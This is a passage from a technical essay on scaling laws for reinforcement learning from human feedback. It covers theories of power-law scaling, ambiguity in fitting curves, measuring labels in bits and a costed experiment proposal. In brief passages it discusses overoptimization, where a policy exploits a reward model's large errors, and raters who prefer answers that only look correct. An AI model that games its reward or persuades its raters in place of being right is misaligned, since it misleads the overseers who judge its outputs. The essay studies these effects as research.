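Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures agreed closely, and the headline figure barely changed whichever was used. This weakens the objection that code is a misleading test, at least for these models. It doesn't rule out a distortion in OpenAI's series, which comes from one company's code and from models that nobody else can measure.

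The date term in this formula covers everything except loss that changed over the 18 months. That includes feedback, but also longer reasoning, better examples for the model to imitate, and any skill that base models gained without lowering their average loss. The 52% is therefore closer to an upper estimate of what feedback added than to a measurement of it. The formula also assumes the same yearly gain for weak and strong base models. If better base models learn more from the same reinforcement learning, as happened in chess, the gain would be larger at lower losses, and a single coefficient would hide that difference.

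The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90, but Ivanov fitted it to existing models and didn't use it to predict later ones. With 19 models and three coefficients, one unusual company can change the fit a good deal. Restricting the data to models from one laboratory changed the result more than his other checks did, although 52% stayed within every error range. He left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine.

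Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading closed models. Those models improve faster, and 6.9 points a year would be 42% of Epoch AI's figure of 16.6. Closed laboratories may also get more than 6.9 points from post-training, since they can spend more on it. The estimate also comes from a period when developers could improve pretraining as well. If something prevented them from lowering the loss, they would put more money and research into feedback and longer reasoning, and the rate of improvement at a fixed loss might differ from the one Ivanov measured.

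## What a general law would have to show

Ivanov's formula combines the effect of feedback with the effects of every other change that doesn't alter a base model's loss, so a developer can't use it to predict how much another 100,000 labels would improve a model. A general law for feedback would let developers make that prediction for new models and tasks. It would need a theoretical or empirical reason to expect its particular formula, data that rule out rival formulas, a unit for measuring feedback, and constants that hold when the algorithm, task, starting model or human raters change. Even the laws for pretraining only partly meet these requirements.

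### Theories of the power law

A theory can give researchers a reason to expect a curve to continue beyond the data if it derives the exponent from something they can measure separately, but a close fit alone cannot.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that the examples in a dataset vary in only d independent ways that matter for the task. The examples then lie on a d-dimensional surface, the data manifold. A network with N parameters divides this surface into about N regions, each roughly N^(−1/d) wide, and fits a flat approximation within each one. The error of a flat approximation grows as the square of the region's width, and the loss grows as the square of the error. The reducible loss therefore falls as

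N^(−4/d)

If d is 10, the exponent is 0.4. Halving the width of the regions requires 2^10 (1,024) times as many parameters and divides the reducible loss by 16.

To test this, they trained networks to imitate randomly generated ones with 2 to 19 inputs, and estimated d from the distances between neighboring points in the trained networks' final layers. The exponents closely matched 4/d. The match was worse for language, where Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions but the estimate for a small GPT-2 model was at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, because 4/d is only a minimum and simple structure in the data can raise the exponent. But a minimum of 0.044, from d = 90, is little help in forecasting an exponent of 0.076. The method of estimating d also becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

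Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data, since the distance from a new example to the nearest training example also shrinks as more data fills the surface. They predicted a different law for a plentiful resource. If a network is too small, for example, extra data only reduces the effect of which examples it happened to see, and the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1, whatever the data or network. Their experiments confirmed this. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that both laws hold at once in linear models, where the exponent is 1 for the plentiful resource and depends on the data for the scarce one. Researchers who add labels to a reward model that is too small could therefore find an exponent of 1 without learning anything about how much labels are worth.

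Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose instead that a model learns separate skills and facts, starting with those it needs most often. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model that has learned the first n skills has a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α). The number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count, so the exponent for parameters is α. Each skill also takes a minimum number of examples to learn, so the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

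This theory explains how a smooth loss curve can coexist with abilities that appear suddenly. On an artificial dataset of 500 tasks, networks learned each task abruptly while the average loss followed a power law. Language is messier. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that predicting them depends on several skills. The theory's prediction for data also comes out too low when applied to the main published fits:

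| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Predicted exponent for data | Fitted exponent for data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the skills theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The skills and manifold theories may be compatible, since *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a model that contains both as limiting cases.

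*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes the power law to overlap between the network's internal representations. A language model represents each token or concept as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the network's width. More than 50,000 tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere. For geometric reasons, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss from this interference, almost regardless of how common each concept is.

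Liu and colleagues measured an exponent for width of 0.91 ± 0.04 in four public families of models. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as width to the power 2.52, so an exponent of 1 for width would mean 0.40 for parameters. The refit of DeepMind's data gives 0.35. Liu and colleagues' theory matches the language results more closely than the manifold theory did, but it does not cover the amount of data or the number of training steps.

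Later proposals disagree about whether the exponent depends on the text. In Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, the loss includes one part that is inversely proportional to the network's depth and another that is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) generalizes this work and proposes that common mechanisms fix the exponents, while the data and the network's design change only the coefficients. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, instead calculate the exponent for data from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable numbers, and it matched the measured exponents on a collection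 of simple stories and one of Wikipedia articles. If the exponent for data depends on these properties, it can't be the same for all text.

### When the policy writes its own data

All these theories describe a network that learns a fixed target from a fixed source of examples. A reward model tested on held-out comparisons roughly fits that description, so it would not be surprising if its loss followed a power law. The description does not fit a policy trained on the reward model's scores.

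Bahri and colleagues assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training examples, and their distribution shifts with every update. Sharma and Kaplan gave this as a reason their theory may be hard to apply in that setting. The skills theory has a related problem because it relies on skills having fixed frequencies. A policy trains on a skill only when its outputs use that skill, so a skill that never appears in them earns no reward, however often users would want it.

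The theories also predict average error, while reinforcement learning favors answers that the reward model overrates by unusually large amounts. Suppose a reward model is off by 0.1 points on each of 10,000 possible answers, except for one bad answer that it scores 10 points too high. The mean squared error is 0.02, and about half of it comes from that one answer. New labels that removed every small error would halve the mean squared error, but a policy that maximizes the score could still give the bad answer every time.

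A theory of feedback also has to explain overoptimization, the rise and fall in true quality as the proxy reward keeps rising.

Researchers have parts of a general theory. The √KL pattern accounts for the rise in reward, and Kwa and colleagues' proofs show which reward errors can stop it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues' theory of competing strategies applies to rewards that a program can check. None of this work derives the coefficients α and β in Gao and colleagues' law from the number and consistency of human labels.

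### Formulas that fit equally well

Even a correct theory would need measurements that could have contradicted it. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, 2.5 and 2.25 at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. A power law with a floor of 2 fits these exactly:

L = 2 + C^(−0.301)

A power law without a floor, L = 2.96·C^(−0.0625), comes within 3% of every point. Extending both gives:

| Compute | Measured loss | With a floor | Without a floor |
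| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.96 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.22 |
| 1,000 | – | 2.13 | 1.92 |
| 10,000 | – | 2.06 | 1.67 |

The model has almost stopped improving according to one formula but can still improve a lot according to the other, and the exponents differ by a factor of almost five. Liu similarly notes that the exponents in early scaling laws were biased because the fits assumed no floor.

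The exact fit isn't evidence for the floor, because the formula has three adjustable numbers and there are only three points. It is also sensitive to noise. If the middle loss were 2.55 instead of 2.50, the fitted floor would be 1.65 and the predicted loss at 10,000 units would be 1.92. Another run at 1,000 units would do much more to settle the question, because the two forecasts differ by 0.2 nats there. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) also includes a toy simulation in a section on how tricky such fits are in practice.

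The true curve may also change direction beyond the data. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, use a formula in which the exponent changes smoothly at one or more breaks. With one break it is

L = E + k·x^(−a)·(1 + (x/x_b)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

Here x is the resource and x_b is the location of the break. Well before the break, the exponent is a; well after it, the exponent is a + c. The parameter f sets how gradual the change is. This formula extrapolated considerably better than competing formulas on the results its authors collected. With more breaks, it can describe double descent, in which error falls, rises for a while and falls again, and models' sudden improvements on arithmetic.

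Its flexibility requires many adjustable numbers, six with one break and three more for each further break. Data from before a break may also contain almost no trace of it, so even a careful fit to those data may not reveal it. With c = 0.1 and f = 0.2, the reducible loss of a run that uses a tenth of the resource at the break differs from an unbroken power law by less than one part in a million. At a thousand times the break, the reducible loss is half what the unbroken law predicts.

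Published studies often leave out details readers need to compare formulas. *(Mis)Fitting* surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that 45 gave a formula, 28 described how they fitted it and 19 provided their analysis code. Most papers that reported how many data points they fitted used fewer than 50. Only 13 papers trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters, and researchers had no agreed limit on extrapolation. These omissions matter because a fitting program that stopped too early distorted DeepMind's published constants.

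Studies of feedback have the same problem, with less data. A sigmoid and a log-linear law both fitted the first 200 updates of Cheng, Huang and colleagues' runs, but the curve that better fitted later updates varied from run to run.

### What one comparison is worth

A pretraining law can count tokens. The obvious equivalent for feedback is the number of comparisons, but two comparisons can differ greatly in how much they teach. Information theory gives a maximum. If a reward model expects people to prefer the first answer with probability p, the average information in the label is at most

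H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its highest value, one bit, when p is 0.5. If the reward model is already 95% sure, the label carries at most 0.29 bits. Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 labels therefore contain at most 64,832 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, less than many emails. The summaries that people compared contain far more information, but the reward model learns what people prefer only from the labels.

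Disagreement between annotators further reduces the information in each label. Suppose each annotator sides with the majority 84% of the time, the figure implied by 73% agreement if all pairs are equally contentious. About 0.63 bits of each label are then noise. If either response is equally likely beforehand to be the majority's choice, one label provides 0.37 bits about which it is. A second annotator's label on the same pair raises the total to 0.57 bits, so it adds only about half as much as the first.

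Other kinds of feedback have different limits. Picking the best of 16 answers can provide up to 4 bits. An automatic check provides at most 1 bit, and only 0.08 bits on average if the policy solves the problem 1% of the time.

Bits measure how surprising a label is, regardless of its importance. A label that shows whether people prefer "positive" or "Positive." may carry as much information as one that distinguishes a safe medical answer from a dangerous one. So although bits are a better unit than labels for comparing noisy raters with consistent ones, they don't measure how much the policy will improve.

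KL divergence and compute are even less suitable as substitutes:

| Change | Labels | Bits from people | KL divergence | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second annotator judges every pair | doubles | rises by about 56% in the example above | may hardly change | hardly changes |
| People label the same number of more informative pairs | same | rises | may change | rises, because selecting pairs takes work |
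| The policy trains longer on the same reward model | same | same | usually rises | rises |
| The reward model picks the best of 100 answers instead of 10 | same | same | rises from 1.40 to 3.62 nats | rises about tenfold |

A general law would therefore need at least three inputs: how much information people provide, how far the policy has moved and how much compute was used. Pretraining laws already treat parameters and data separately for the same reason. A formula based on labels alone could hold only while the raters, the method of choosing pairs and the training procedure all stayed the same. Asghari and colleagues cut the number of labels needed tenfold by changing the last two.

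### Which constants stay constant

The evidence suggests that no single set of constants describes gains from feedback, which limits how useful a law could be. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n and reinforcement learning needed different formulas. At ByteDance, how long training helped depended on whether a program could check the task's answers. Tan and colleagues' maximum exponent was roughly half as large for Llama 3 as for Qwen2.5. Nobody has fitted the law of overoptimization to verdicts from even one group of human raters, so its constants can't yet be compared across groups.

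The distinction in *Neural Scaling Universality* suggests a weaker requirement, that only the coefficients change from one setting to another. A developer could then take the exponent as given and measure the coefficients with a few small runs. Whether this requirement holds is unsettled even in pretraining. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs only shift the curve, but *(Mis)Fitting* contrasts this with later work by Poli and colleagues, which suggests that design may have a larger effect. Tan and colleagues' results don't meet the weaker requirement either, because the exponent differs between their model families.

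When Bahri and colleagues grouped 100 categories of photographs into broader ones, the exponent for data stayed the same, but it changed when they added noise to the photographs. If feedback behaves similarly, a law might still hold after a change in the question that raters answer, but not after a change in the kind of prompts. This is a guess by analogy, but it would be inexpensive to test.

The most encouraging evidence of constancy over time comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), who estimated upper limits on post-trained models' scores. Using about 7,000 saved models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks, they fitted curves to earlier generations and tested them on later ones. The limits were mostly stable, which is impressive given how much post-training methods changed over those years. But the input to this law is pretraining compute, so it can't predict what more feedback would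 add.

### An experiment with human judges

Testing all four requirements together would require human judges, several settings and forecasts published in advance. One possible design covers all 16 combinations of two tasks, two separately recruited groups of raters, two starting models from different families and two training algorithms. The tasks could be summarizing articles and giving everyday advice, and the algorithms would be reinforcement learning with a reward model and DPO.

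For each task and group of raters, people would compare a million pairs of answers from a mixed pool of models. Policies with different starting models and algorithms could then use the same labels. The reward models would have to be large enough that larger ones did no better, so that the number of labels, rather than model size, limited performance.

For each combination, researchers would train policies on 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 labels. They would save every policy at five distances from its starting point and have other members of the same group of raters compare its answers with the starting model's. They would estimate the peak win rate by fitting a curve to the five results, because taking the highest one would favor lucky measurements. They would then publish a forecast from each rival formula before training the 16 policies with a million labels each.

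The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* cost about $0.30 per judgment. At that price, and with 2,500 judgments for each win rate, the costs would be roughly:

| Purpose | Judgments | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training labels, 4 sets of 1 million | 4,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Win rates for 96 policies at 5 distances | 1,200,000 | $360,000 |
| Second labels on 10,000 pairs per set | 40,000 | $12,000 |
| Specialist checks of 50 answers per policy, at $20 each | 4,800 | $96,000 |
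| Total | about 5.2 million | about $1.7 million |

Compute for training the 96 policies would be extra. The specialist checks are included because raters can prefer an answer that only looks right. If the win rate kept rising while specialists found more errors, the law would describe how well policies persuade raters.

Averaging over more combinations makes it easier to tell formulas apart. Suppose the win rates at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels are 60%, 66% and 72%. A log-linear law predicts 78% at a million. A sigmoid that starts at 50% and levels off at 82% fits the same three points but predicts 76.5%. If each peak has a standard error of one point, a straight line fitted to all five label amounts gives a forecast with a standard error of about 1.3 points, or 1.7 including the error in the final measurement. A single combination therefore couldn't separate the two curves. Averaging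 over 16 would reduce the error to about 0.4 points if the errors were independent. Shared labels and random differences between training runs would make it somewhat larger, so the budget leaves little margin.

A cheaper version would collect a million labels for just one task and one group of raters, and 100,000 for each of the other three sets. It would cost about $800,000 in total. It would still test whether the constants agree across all 16 combinations, but it would test the extrapolation with only four policies.

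The same measurements could test the explanation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which predicts that the best distance grows by about 2.3 nats with every tenfold increase in labels, or by 6.9 nats between 1,000 and a million. The actual increases might be larger, because reinforcement learning also moves policies in ways unrelated to the reward. But each tenfold increase in labels should still add roughly the same distance, and if it doesn't, the explanation would need replacing.

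The second labels would show how often raters in each group agree. Researchers could then plot win rates against the number of labels and against estimated bits. If the two groups' curves differed on the first plot but matched on the second, bits would be the better unit. If the curves differed on both plots and had different exponents, developers would have to measure the law again for every new group of raters.
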